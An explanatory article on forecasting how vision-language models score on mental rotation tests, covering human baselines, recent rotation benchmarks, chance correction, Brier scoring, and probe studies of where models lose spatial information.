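# Predicting how language models will score on spatial rotation puzzles, and what forecasting for new tasks requires

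## What is a spatial rotation puzzle, and what does predicting a score on one involve?

A spatial rotation puzzle is a question about how an object looks when it is turned. The solver may decide whether two pictures show the same object from different sides, or pick the picture that shows how an object will look after a certain turn. Psychologists use the term mental rotation for the skill of judging the result of a turn without moving anything. They have measured it in people since the early 1970s, and engineering schools often test their students on it. Recently, researchers have given the same tests to vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images.

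Spatial rotation puzzles are a good place to study how to forecast what a coming model will be able to do. The tests are short and easy to mark, and psychologists have half a century of data on how people do on them. Yet models' scores have been hard to predict. To understand why, one needs to know what solving the puzzles involves and exactly what a forecast would be predicting.

### Shepard and Metzler's experiment

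Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, measured how long people take to recognise that two drawings show the same shape. Each object consisted of ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. A computer drew every object from 18 directions, 20 degrees apart around a vertical axis, and the experimenters chose seven of those views and paired the drawings. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, with orientations differing by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, the objects were mirror images, like a left and a right glove, so no rotation could make them match.

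The "different" pairs were mirror images because people could have told plainly different shapes apart by spotting an odd feature, without rotating anything in their heads.

Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions. A timer started when each pair appeared, half a second after a tone. The subject stopped it by pulling a right-hand lever for "same" or a left-hand lever for "different". Subjects tried to answer quickly while making few mistakes, and they got 3.2% of the pairs wrong.

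For the "same" pairs, average time climbed from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person, and it climbed in a straight line. Shepard and Metzler checked each of the eight subjects on two kinds of rotation and found no significant curvature in any of the 16 cases. They put the average rate at roughly 60 degrees per second, which gives a rule of thumb for the time $T$ at an angle of $\theta$ degrees:

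$$T(\theta) \approx 1 + \frac{\theta}{60} \text{ seconds}$$

A difference of 120 degrees should therefore take about 3 seconds. The rule fits the quicker subjects best, since someone who took 6 seconds at 180 degrees was working at about 36 degrees per second.

Some pairs of drawings differed by a rotation in the plane of the paper, like the turning of a clock hand, which changes only the drawing's orientation. Others differed by a rotation in depth, which hides some faces of the object and exposes others, so the two drawings may look quite different. People took no longer to compare the pairs rotated in depth, so they seem to have imagined turning a solid object rather than a flat picture, which is also what they reported doing.

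Later work has confirmed that response time rises in a straight line with angle, but it has raised doubts about whether people always rotate the object smoothly in their minds. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, showed similar block figures to 19 people in virtual reality and found the usual trend. But single trials varied a great deal, and some answers at large angles came too fast for a steady rotation. In one version, subjects could turn an object with a thumbstick while it was hidden from view. They made about one move per trial, averaging 73 degrees, and typically stopped with the two objects still up to 45 degrees apart. Khazoum and colleagues conclude that people can also jump to a new orientation and compare the objects from there.

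### Two tests for groups

Timing lever pulls one person at a time is slow. Vandenberg and Kuse (1978), in *Mental Rotations, a Group Test of Three-Dimensional Spatial Visualization*, built a paper-and-pencil test from the same block figures. *Analyzing the Influence of Video Game and Music Engagement on Technical Skills*, a study plan for dental students, describes the test's 20 items. Each has a model figure on the left and four figures to its right, exactly two of which show the model rotated. In half of the items, the wrong figures are rotated mirror images of the model. In the other half, they are different structures, without Shepard and Metzler's precaution. The recommended time limit is two periods of three minutes.

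The original sheets survive only as copies of copies, so most researchers who want the test will need a redrawn one. The page for the *Vandenberg & Kuse Mental Rotation Test (Redrawn version)* offers a 24-item form, because some groups score too close to full marks on 20 items. Its owners supply it only to faculty and graduate students, who must keep it out of general circulation. That rule predates language models, but it is now useful for testing them too, because any test that circulates freely may be in a model's training data.

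In the Revised Purdue test, the solver sees one object before and after an unknown turn, works out the turn, applies it to a second object, and picks the result from five drawings (Monjoree and Yan, 2026, *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*). Each of the 30 items contains eight drawings. Monjoree and Yan (2024), in *AI's Spatial Intelligence*, counted 14 items that need a turn around only one axis and 16 that need turns around several.

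The test is called "revised" because it corrects faulty drawings in the 1970s original. Yoon's 2011 *Psychometric properties of the Revised Purdue Spatial Visualization Tests* evaluated a corrected version on 1,022 undergraduates. The current form runs from easy items to difficult ones, according to the page for the *Revised Purdue Spatial Visualization Test (Revised PSVT:R)*.

The items with the biggest or most complicated turns are not the hardest on either test, although the 1971 result would suggest they should be. Yoon found that ordering the Purdue items by complexity of rotation did not order them by difficulty, and suspected that the shapes themselves played a part. For the Vandenberg and Kuse test, Caissie, Vigneau and Bors (2009), in *What does the Mental Rotation Test Measure?*, found no significant link between an item's angle and its difficulty. Two features of the figures, hidden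 parts and the type of configuration, accounted for 53% of the variation in difficulty. These findings don't contradict Shepard and Metzler, who timed people who were nearly always right. People take longer when the angle is larger, but their errors seem to come largely from other causes.

The drawing style is one source of error in the Purdue test. The drawings are isometric, meaning parallel edges stay parallel and nothing shrinks with distance, and some of them look like flat patterns. Bartlett and Dorribo Camba (2022), in *Isometric Projection as a Threat to Validity in the PSVT:R*, picked out 72 suspect drawings and asked 111 engineering students which ones looked like solid objects. At least half of the students rejected 29 of them, which make up 19% of the test's answer options.

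For example, the test's first author placed item 8 at 24th of 30 based on its rotation, but Yoon's students found it among the easiest. Most students in the 2022 study didn't see any of its four wrong options as solid objects, so the right answer may stand out. A score on this test therefore depends on skill at both turning objects and reading engineering drawings, and a forecaster has to account for both.

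### How a picture reaches a model

When a vision-language model is given a picture, software divides the image into small squares called patches, and the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder then refines each list using the others, so that, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the lists capture both local detail and overall structure. A connector, often a small neural network, converts the lists into the format that the language model uses for tokens, the word-sized pieces in which it handles text. In the design that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes, the language model processes the converted patches as if they were words, alongside the question. The model learns to produce only text; the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training leaves the picture tokens out of the quantity it minimises. According to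 *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging then reduces these to 256 tokens. If the eight drawings of a Purdue item filled such an image evenly, each would get about 32 tokens. Information can be lost at any of these steps.

### What a forecast has to state

A capability forecast is a probability distribution over the score of model $m$ on task $t$ under protocol $p$. If $S_{m,t,p}$ is the number of items the model gets right, a forecast for the Purdue test assigns a probability to each value of $S_{m,t,p}$ from 0 to 30. People usually shorten this to a statement about a threshold, such as "a 70% chance of at least 24 right".

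The definition includes the protocol $p$ because it can change the score. The protocol covers the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the form of the picture. Different models can process the same picture differently. A square image of 1,024 pixels a side comes to 1,024 patches in an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, and to 1,369 tokens by the formula Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Anthropic also shrinks any picture that exceeds a limit, which is 1,568 tokens for some models and 4,784 for others, so the same detailed scan may lose more detail in one model than in another. If a forecast doesn't specify $p$, two careful testers can get different scores, and no one can tell whether the forecast was right.

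The amount of evidence a forecaster has depends on which scores already exist. Scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every model and a column for every task, where each cell holds a score under one fixed protocol.

Sometimes the forecaster has to predict a new model's score on a task that earlier models have already attempted. Those earlier results show how hard the task has been and how fast scores have risen. The forecaster must still guess how much the new model has improved, and the main danger is a sudden jump in scores.

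When the model is known but the task is new, the forecaster has the model's scores on older tasks and must judge which of those tasks the new one resembles. This is difficult for a rotation puzzle because it resembles both geometry and picture matching, and a model may be strong at one and weak at the other.

When both the model and the task are new, the row and the column are both empty. A simple way to see the trouble is to split the score, on some suitable scale, into parts:

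$$\text{score}_{m,t} = \text{ability}_m - \text{difficulty}_t + \text{fit}_{m,t}$$

The last term, the fit, is whatever general ability and general difficulty fail to explain, such as a weakness for mirror images in a model that is otherwise strong. A forecaster can work out a known task's difficulty from earlier scores on it, and a known model's ability from its scores on other tasks. When both the task and the model are new, the forecaster has to guess both quantities, and the errors combine. If one guess is typically off by 10 points and the other by 15, and the errors are independent, the combined error is typically about 18 points. That figure leaves out any error from the fit, about which there is no direct evidence. A forecaster can practice by hiding a row and a column in a table of old scores and predicting the cell where they cross. But the hidden task is one that people had already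 thought of setting, so this is easier than forecasting a score on a new task.

Forecasters can learn something about a new task before any model attempts it by giving it to people. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tested four models of that time on 37 geometric concepts. The longer people needed for a concept, the worse the models did on it, with a correlation of −0.73. The models' accuracy also fell as human response times rose on tasks that involved counting objects or judging rotated letters. Budny and colleagues propose using human response time to predict failures on new tasks. It may well help to rank items from likely successes to likely failures, but it does not by itself predict how many items a model will miss.

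### Chance level and the Brier score

A raw score means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. Chance is 50% on Shepard and Metzler's same-or-different pairs. It is 20% on the Purdue test, which has five options per item, so a guesser gets 6 of the 30 items right on average. Each item on the Vandenberg and Kuse test requires choosing two figures from four, which allows six possible pairs, so a guesser gets both right one time in six.

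Scores from guessing also vary by chance. About nine in ten people who guess on every Purdue item will get between 3 and 9 right. In 2024, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 got 5, 7 and 5 right in tests that Monjoree and Yan report. These scores all fall within the range expected from guessing, so they are not evidence of skill.

To compare tests with different chance levels, one can rescale a score $s$ by the chance level $c$:

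$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

A raw score of 60% becomes 20% on a two-way choice and 50% on the Purdue test. The formula assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Someone who rules out two of the five options on every item and guesses among the rest will average 10 out of 30 without solving any of them.

The Brier score measures how good a forecast was. Let $f$ be the stated probability of an event, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is $(f - o)^2$, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a model will get at least 24 Purdue items right. If it does, the score is $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. If it does not, the score is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time. To score a full distribution, one can average the Brier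 scores at several thresholds.

On average, the rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 95% can expect a worse score of about 0.27. But the exaggerator gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten, so it takes many forecasts to tell the two apart.

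## How have models scored on rotation tests, and which puzzles do they miss?

In early 2025, vision-language models did little better than guessing on most spatial puzzles. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 13 leading models on four kinds of spatial reasoning, including mental rotation, and the models typically scored around chance. Models also scored near chance on the rotation items of the SPACE benchmark, from about the same time.

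Since then, researchers have built larger tests with fixed pictures and answer options. Most of these tests have a separate score for rotation, which helps forecasters because the overall scores average rotation with skills as different as paper folding and counting.

### What the tests contain

Most rotation items require the solver to pick a turned copy of an object from a set of lookalikes. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate nearly all of the 1,180 items in *SpatialViz-Bench*, so they can generate new ones if the answers leak into training data. One of the benchmark's 12 tasks uses flat patterns. Another uses stacks of cubes, and its wrong options are mirror images or stacks with a cube missing. People answered 82.46% of the whole test correctly.

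*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) presents 800 items, 100 for each of eight tasks. The wrong options for its rotation items include mirror images and objects turned by the wrong angle. People averaged 80% across the eight tasks, while every model averaged below 50%.

*PURESPACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) uses generated solid blocks with several levels, like terraced buildings, turned by 45 degrees around a vertical axis. In the easy items, the three wrong options are different objects. In the hard items, each wrong option is the correct object with one corner moved. Rotation and two other tasks each have 1,200 items at each level of difficulty.

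Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2025) introduced SpinBench in *AxisBench*. In some items, the solver sees an object, reads that it spins by, say, 135 degrees clockwise, and picks the resulting view from four pictures. In others, the solver sees an object before and after a turn and decides whether it went clockwise or counterclockwise. The test has 2,599 items of 51 subtypes, and people got 91.2% of the items right.

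*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of views of a stack of boxes, cubes or cans, 90 or 180 degrees apart. The solver has to work out which objects visible in the first view would be hidden in the second. In one version, the solver types how many there are. In another, the solver chooses from five pictures, only one of which highlights the right objects.

MindCube is the largest of these tests but probably the least relevant to turning objects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, it has 21,154 questions about scenes shown from a few viewpoints. People score about 95% on a subset, and frontier models score far lower. Only one of its three parts is about rotation, and most of the questions are in another part, so the overall score is of little use for forecasting scores on rotation puzzles.

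### How models have scored

The table below covers only items that require turning something. The last column rescales the best model's score to account for chance. The SpinBench percentages are approximate, because they come from chance-corrected scores of 0.67 for people and 0.21 for the model.

| Rotation items | Chance level | People | Best model tested (year of its release) | Best model, rescaled |
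|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialViz-Bench, flat patterns | 25% | 90% | o1 (2024), 62.5% | 50% |
| SpatialViz-Bench, stacks of cubes | 25% | 79% | Llama 4 Maverick (2025), 40% | 20% |
| SpinBench, stated turn | 25% | about 75% | InternVL3.5-38B (2025), about 41% | 21% |
| Mind's Eye | 25% | 81% | LLaVA 1.6 (2024), 36% | 14% |
| PureSpace, easy | 25% | 97% | GPT-5 (2025), 40% | 20% |
| PureSpace, hard | 25% | 91% | GPT-4o (2024), 34% | 12% |
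| Spatial-IQ, 90 degrees, five pictures | 20% | 96.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), 42% | 27% |

Apart from the flat patterns, the best scores all fall between 12% and 27% after rescaling, although the objects, turns and wrong options differ considerably between tests. Four of the groups tested GPT-4o, and it scored between 25% and 37% on the rotation items each time. Someone who knew its score on one of these tests could have guessed the others fairly well.

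Overall scores would have been a much worse guide. InternVL3-38B had the highest overall score on SpinBench, 73.8%, but its chance-corrected score for mental rotation was only 0.19. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SpatialViz-Bench in 2025 with 44.66% overall but scored 32.5% on the stacks of cubes.

Some of the better results may be luck. SpatialViz-Bench has only 80 items with stacks of cubes, and a language model that never saw the pictures got 35% of them right, more than either Gemini 2.5 Pro or o1. The same model got 15% on the flat patterns, so its two scores average 25%, the score expected from guessing. In Mind's Eye, guessing on 100 four-option items will usually give between 17 and 33 correct answers. The study tested 18 models, and one of them could exceed that range by chance, so a top score of 36 is weak evidence that any of them can rotate an object.

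People find it easier to name the direction of a turn than to imagine its result. When naming directions in SpinBench, they had chance-corrected scores of 1.00 (no mistakes) for cars and 0.93 for household objects. The best models scored 0.23 and 0.14 on the same tasks.

None of these results cover the strongest current models. The models in the 2025 papers date from that year or earlier, as do those in Mind's Eye, although it came out in 2026. Spatial-IQ covers the newest of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

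Recent scores are hard to find. Epoch AI copies its SpatialViz-Bench figures from the paper because no live leaderboard carries current ones. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) introduced a new test devoted to object rotation and called rotation a persistent weakness, but the earlier findings it builds on come from two 2025 tests, SpinBench and LRR-Bench. The table's figure of about 40% reflects where models stood up to early 2026 and is a poor estimate of what the best model would score at the end of 2026.

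### Does a larger model do better?

Zhang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within four families, where size is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Some skills, such as judging which of two objects is on the left, improved steadily with size.

Models' ability to recognise a car from different angles improved suddenly with model size. In one task, the solver must find the odd one out among four pictures, three of which show the same car. In the InternVL3 family, the chance-corrected score was −0.10 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.23 with 2 billion and 0.96 with 8 billion.

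Mental rotation scores hardly improved with model size. InternVL3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters scored between −0.04 and 0.03, and only the 38-billion-parameter model did better, at 0.19. The newer InternVL3.5 family showed the same pattern, with the largest model scoring 0.21. The largest Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, both scored just 0.04.

Extrapolating from the smaller InternVL models would have given a prediction of about zero for the largest. The two scores near 0.2 could be the start of a jump like the one for cars, or they could be close to the highest these model families can reach through size alone. SpinBench has no data on models above 38 billion parameters, so its results can't show which is right.

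Doing well on a related task doesn't guarantee a high rotation score either. In Spatial-IQ, when models had to type their answers, Qwen3.5-27B was the best at counting the objects in a stack but ranked seventh of eight on rotation. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on rotation and third on counting.

### How good are people?

How far models lag behind people depends on how the people had to answer. When Rim and colleagues had them type the number of objects that a 90-degree turn would hide, people got 46.4% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 40.1%. When the task was to choose from five pictures instead, people got 96.5% and Claude got 41.7%. People evidently understood the turn but probably had trouble getting the exact count, since missing one object makes the whole answer wrong.

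Typed answers can also make a model look more able than it is. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, typed the right number 25.7% of the time, but typing the same common small number every time might have scored about as well. When it chose from five pictures instead, it scored 19.3%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. GPT 5.4 fell from 35.1% with typed answers to 22.3% with pictures.

Human scores also depend on who took the test and what practice they had. The people tested in Spatial-IQ were in-house annotators at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They answered 100 questions of one kind in a row, after three warm-up questions with feedback. Li and colleagues used 16 people and 60 questions. In Mind's Eye, 30 adults answered 40 questions each, and their accuracy fell from over 80% on easy items to as low as 25% on hard ones, so their average of 80% depends heavily on how many hard items they got.

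The human baseline varies even within one test. People scored 91.2% on SpinBench overall, but only about 75% on its mental rotation items.

A forecast that a model will "reach human level" on rotation is too vague to score, because "human level" could mean 46% or 97% on Spatial-IQ alone.

### Do models miss the puzzles that people find hard?

Trying a new puzzle yourself is a good way to predict how a model will do on it only if models tend to miss the items that people find hard, and the evidence on that is mixed.

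Zhang and colleagues timed people on SpinBench and compared the times with the models' average accuracy on each of the 51 subtypes. Models tended to score lower on subtypes that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.54. Human times account for only 29% of the variation in accuracy, so a forecaster who used them to predict each subtype's score would make errors about 16% smaller than one who predicted the average score for every subtype.

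Part of this link may come from the answer format. Some subtypes have two options and others have three or four. More options take people longer to look through and lower the score a model can get by guessing.

Budny and colleagues found a much closer link for rotated letters, but over a narrower range of items. They tested 3,744 pairs, each made up of one of the 26 letters and either a copy of itself or a mirror image, at 36 different angles. People judged 79.6% of the pairs correctly. Four models averaged 56.7%, and guessing would get 50%. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference, and three models trained to reason at length, including o3, averaged 58.1%.

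The models made more mistakes at larger angles, especially beyond 75 degrees. The correlation between the time people took and model accuracy was −0.88, but it was calculated from only ten averages, for angles up to 90 degrees. People take longer at larger angles, so anything else that changes steadily with angle would also correlate strongly with their time. The correlation doesn't show whether a model will make more mistakes on an R than on a G at the same angle.

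#### Cases where human difficulty fails as a guide

On PureSpace, many models did no worse on the hard items than on the easy ones. GPT-4o scored higher on the hard items (44.5%) than on the easy ones (36.3%) across the three tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that the models' accuracy had no clear relationship with difficulty.

The results are less erratic for the rotation items alone. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and both versions of Gemini 2.5 scored 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones. But of the ten open models, five did better on the easy items and five on the hard ones.

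The hard rotation items were not very hard for people. The human percentages are consistent with five mistakes in 160 answers on the easy items and 15 in 160 on the hard ones. In PureSpace, "hard" is mostly the designers' label for items whose wrong options look alike.

In Mind's Eye, human accuracy fell steeply from easy to hard items, but the models' accuracy showed no such drop and stayed between 20% and 45%. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that the models cannot perform the mental operation at any level of difficulty.

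Models sometimes do worse on tasks that people find easier. In SpatialViz-Bench, people scored highest on paper folding, at 93.75%, and lowest on counting cubes, at 70.83%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.33% on paper folding and 55% on counting cubes. Across all 12 tasks, the correlation between its scores and the human scores is about 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with so few tasks.

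On SpinBench, people did worst when they had to say which way someone's head had turned from the viewer's point of view, with a chance-corrected score of 0.25. The model Molmo-7B scored 0.94 on those questions, but −0.66, far below chance, when the questions were about the person's own left and right. It had apparently answered from the viewer's side both times, which is correct only for the first kind of question.

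#### Do the findings conflict?

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared different things. Zhang and colleagues compared whole kinds of task, Budny and colleagues compared angles, and Li and colleagues compared sets of wrong options. They also defined difficulty differently. In the two studies that found a link, a difficult item is one that takes people a long time. In PureSpace and Mind's Eye, it is one that the designers made harder, and people did get more of those wrong. The older research on people showed that they can take longer on an item without making more errors on it.

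A model that guesses will score the same on easy items as on hard ones. Most of the models in PureSpace and Mind's Eye were not far above chance on rotation, so their similar scores on easy and hard items are little evidence of which items a model with some skill would miss.

When given more help, all 14 models did better on easy rotation items than on hard ones, as people do. Li and colleagues built a system in which one network works out the object's shape and a drawing program renders the object after rotation, so the vision-language model only has to match the drawing to one of the options. GPT-4o got 98.75% of the easy items and 79.83% of the hard ones with this system. Because the drawing program did the rotation, these scores measure how well the models match similar pictures, not how well they rotate objects.

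The counting task in Spatial-IQ provides similar evidence without outside help. Models gave the correct total for 31.5% of the smallest stacks and 1.0% of the largest, while people's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 69.1%. On this task at least, larger stacks were harder for both.

Guessing cannot explain all of the PureSpace results, though. In the projection task, which asks for the view of an object from above, GPT-4o got 35.67% of the easy items right and 57.25% of the hard ones, and its score on the hard items is far above chance. One possible reason is that each wrong option in a hard item is a slightly altered copy of the right object, so the right option is the one that most resembles the others. A model might find it by comparing only the options.

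Models can also depend on features that make little difference to people. In another experiment, Budny and colleagues had people and models count overlapping shapes. Giving each shape its own colour raised the models' accuracy from 43.9% to 61.7%. People's accuracy hardly changed, from 69.9% to 71.8%, and they were not significantly faster. The researchers suggest that colour helps a model keep track of the shapes in its written reasoning by letting it call them "the red one" and "the blue one". A person who tried both versions would have noticed little difference and would not have foreseen the models' 18-point gain.

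Tools can weaken the link further, because software can do in one command a rotation that would slow a person down. On a set of harder letter pairs, with angles from 90 to 270 degrees, people got 75.2% right, and models without tools scored at chance. But o3 got 88.8% right on 100 such pairs when it could use software to crop and rotate the image.

#### What a forecaster can take from human difficulty

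Before using human difficulty, a forecaster has to check whether the model has any skill at this kind of item under the planned test conditions. If the model will be guessing, the best forecast is the chance level for every item, including those people find trivial. If it has some skill and no tools that do the rotation, human response times can help rank kinds of task, or angles within a task.

Budny and colleagues found that, in a geometry task, models tended to miss the individual trials that people were slow on. None of these studies reports such a link for individual rotation puzzles, so a person who solves a new one at a glance has very little basis for predicting whether a model will solve it too.

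## Which part of the model fails: seeing, passing on what is seen, or reasoning?

A wrong answer to a rotation puzzle doesn't show where the model went wrong. It may have misread the picture, lost visual details before they reached the language model, or recognised the object and then turned it incorrectly. The difference matters to forecasters because developers fix these faults in different ways, and some fixes can raise a rotation score without changing any text score.

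### One puzzle, stage by stage

Suppose a model sees two drawings of a bent arm of cubes and has to decide whether they show the same arm or mirror images.

First, the vision encoder has to record where each cube is and which end of the arm is nearer. Training it to name objects may not prepare it for this, because a chair has the same name from any side. To find out what an encoder has recorded, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to solve the puzzle using only the encoder's output. They can also damage the encoder on purpose. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) masked or shuffled the signal that marks where each patch lies in the image, and scores fell sharply on nearly all the spatial tasks in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

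The connector can lose information too. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) ranked images by how similar their numerical representations were, and found that an image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector differed by 40 to 60%. That is a large change, but it may not affect the information a rotation puzzle needs. Running the same probe on both sides of the connector would test this more directly.

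The language model then has to work out the object's shape, rotate it and compare it with the other drawing. Khazoum and colleagues built a system with separate parts for this work. One part converts a single picture into a 3D representation that software can rotate like a solid object. Another describes the arm as nine steps from cube to cube, such as "up" or "left". The last part compares the two descriptions and determines whether to rotate again. The researchers removed one part at a time and found that the system needed all three. A general vision-language model has no separate part for rotation, so it has to do this work in its ordinary layers or in its written reasoning.

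An experimenter can do these steps for the model one at a time. They can describe the object in text so the model doesn't have to see it, or rotate it with software so the model doesn't have to imagine the turn. If both drawings show the object from the same angle, the model only has to compare them. Using a blank image helps identify answers that don't depend on the picture, such as those that come from a habit of choosing option C.

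### Can encoders tell rotated objects from mirror images?

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested encoders with no language model attached. They used three sizes from each of four families. Google's ViT learned to name the contents of labelled photographs, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same unlabelled picture.

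Each of the seven tasks had 20,000 pairs of pictures. Half the pairs showed the same thing rotated and half showed a mirror image, so guessing would score 50%. Three tasks used strings of three to six characters: common English words, random letters and invented symbols. Two used realistic scenes of fruit on a table, seen from directly above or from a lower angle. The other two used block figures. In the easier one, the figure turned only around a vertical axis, as in Shepard and Metzler's depth pairs. In the harder one, called Free, the height of the viewpoint also changed.

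For each layer of each encoder, the researchers averaged the numbers for all the patches in a picture into one list, $z$. They then trained a small classifier to judge each pair:

$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma\big(h(|f(z_1) - f(z_2)|)\big)$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network that reduces each list to 128 numbers, $h$ weighs the differences between the two results, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

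On the easier block task, every encoder did better than guessing at one or more layers. On Free, the hardest task, 11 of the 12 encoders failed. Only the largest DINOv3 showed any ability, and only around layer 18. Mason and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't list the numbers, so it is hard to say how strong that ability was. The paper's title makes the encoders sound more capable than these results suggest. The Purdue items that require turns around several axes are more like Free than like the easier task.

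The middle layers usually gave the best results, and accuracy fell towards the last layers. DINOv3 kept more of the information to the end than the others. A vision-language model that gets its image information only from an encoder's last layers could therefore miss some of the information in the middle layers. Accuracy also fell when the rotation was larger or more of the objects were hidden.

In the layers that did well, the outputs changed with the rotation. As a block figure turned through 360 degrees, the outputs of DINOv2 and DINOv3 traced a smooth loop at layer 16 but not at layer 3.

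How an encoder learns seems to matter a lot. The ViT trained on labels did worse than the other three families. Another Meta encoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, failed at every layer. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 use encoders from the SigLIP 2 family, which, like CLIP, learns from pictures paired with text. Mason and colleagues didn't test that family, and the only encoder that managed Free is a different kind.

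### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe proves that the encoder's representations contain information the probe can extract, but not that the rest of the model uses that information or that the encoder solved the puzzle. The probe in the Mason study, a classifier trained on about 16,000 labelled pairs, may have learned to do part of the comparison itself.

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading a probe can be. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object lay relative to another from the camera's point of view, first with the picture and then with a gray blank in its place. They also trained probes on the language model's internal numbers just before it answered.

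For left and right, the probe was 85% accurate. The model got 82% right with the picture and 49% without it, so it was using the picture.

For above and below, the probe was even more accurate, at 94%. But the model got 59% right with the picture and 60% without it. It tended to answer "above", and the probe had evidently picked up that tendency. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal that the probe had found, the model's accuracy rose to 79%. It rose almost as much with the blank image, so the gain was not evidence that the model had hidden knowledge of the picture.

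The probe was 77% accurate for front and back. The model got 31% right with the picture and 45% without it, so it used the picture but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Liao and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in 14 models. These models did better on other depth questions, so the fault may lie in how they interpret "in front of" and "behind".

Mistakes about depth are especially harmful in rotation puzzles because swapping near and far turns a block figure into its mirror image. If a model makes that mistake in only one of the two drawings, the answer changes from "same" to "different" or vice versa.

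A probe can also fail when the encoder does hold the information. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* introduced BedBench, a test that uses objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. The first probes were trained on only 100 objects and had to recover the number of blocks of each colour from averaged patches. None got more than 3.5% of the objects right. A later probe, which was trained on 800 objects and could focus on particular patches, got 61.7% right from the numbers in Qwen3.5-27B's encoder, and scores were still rising with more training objects. Since Mason and colleagues also averaged the patches, some of the encoders that failed Free may hold more information than their probes could extract.

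### Comparing the encoder with the whole model's answers

In 2024, poor vision seemed the most likely cause. *Vision language models are blind* reported that models did little better than guessing when asked whether two circles overlapped. Budny and colleagues contrast this and other failures on simple tasks with near-perfect human scores. Later studies have attributed more of the failures to the language model.

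*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders with the vision-language models built on them. Most of the tasks used no trained probe. To find the odd object out in a set of pictures, for example, the researchers chose the picture whose encoder output was least like the others'. A good score without a probe is stronger evidence of what the encoder captures, because a trained probe can solve part of the task itself. The researchers did train an extra component for the depth task. The table shows three of the six tasks, all with DINOv2 as the encoder.

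| Task | Chance level | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd object out among 3 or 4 pictures | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Find the same point in two pictures of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

On the odd-one-out task, the closest to mental rotation, the whole model did no better with the pictures than without them. The language model in these tests, Vicuna 1.5, is now old, but Fu and colleagues saw similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL.

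They then looked for the point where the information disappeared. On the four tasks they checked, it was still present after the connector and through most of the language model's layers. In some cases it dropped sharply at the last layer, where the model prepares its answer in words. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples barely helped, so misunderstanding the question was probably not the main problem.

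Finally, Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples per task and adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks, but the gains were less notable on the odd-one-out task. They suggest this is because the task needs more abstract information than light training can supply, and because the training objects differed from those in the test. Their evidence that the language model is the part that fails is therefore weakest on the task most like a rotation puzzle.

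BedBench provides newer evidence, and its objects look more like those in rotation tests. One task shows an object from two opposite sides and asks how many blocks there are of each colour. People got 93.3% of the objects right, while the best of 16 models got 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B got 3.0%, although the probe could recover the counts for 61.7% of objects at the encoder and 65.0% after the connector. Most of the information needed had therefore reached the language model. Training only the language model, on 800 examples, raised Qwen's score to 68.6%.

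Even then, the model did not consistently use what it had learned. It correctly identified the most common colours 35.0% of the time when working from the pictures, and 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that a probe could read the slant of a textured surface almost perfectly from the encoder's first layer, and it places the bottleneck where vision meets language. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised accuracy in several model families without training by directing the model's attention to the parts of the image it had already picked out internally.

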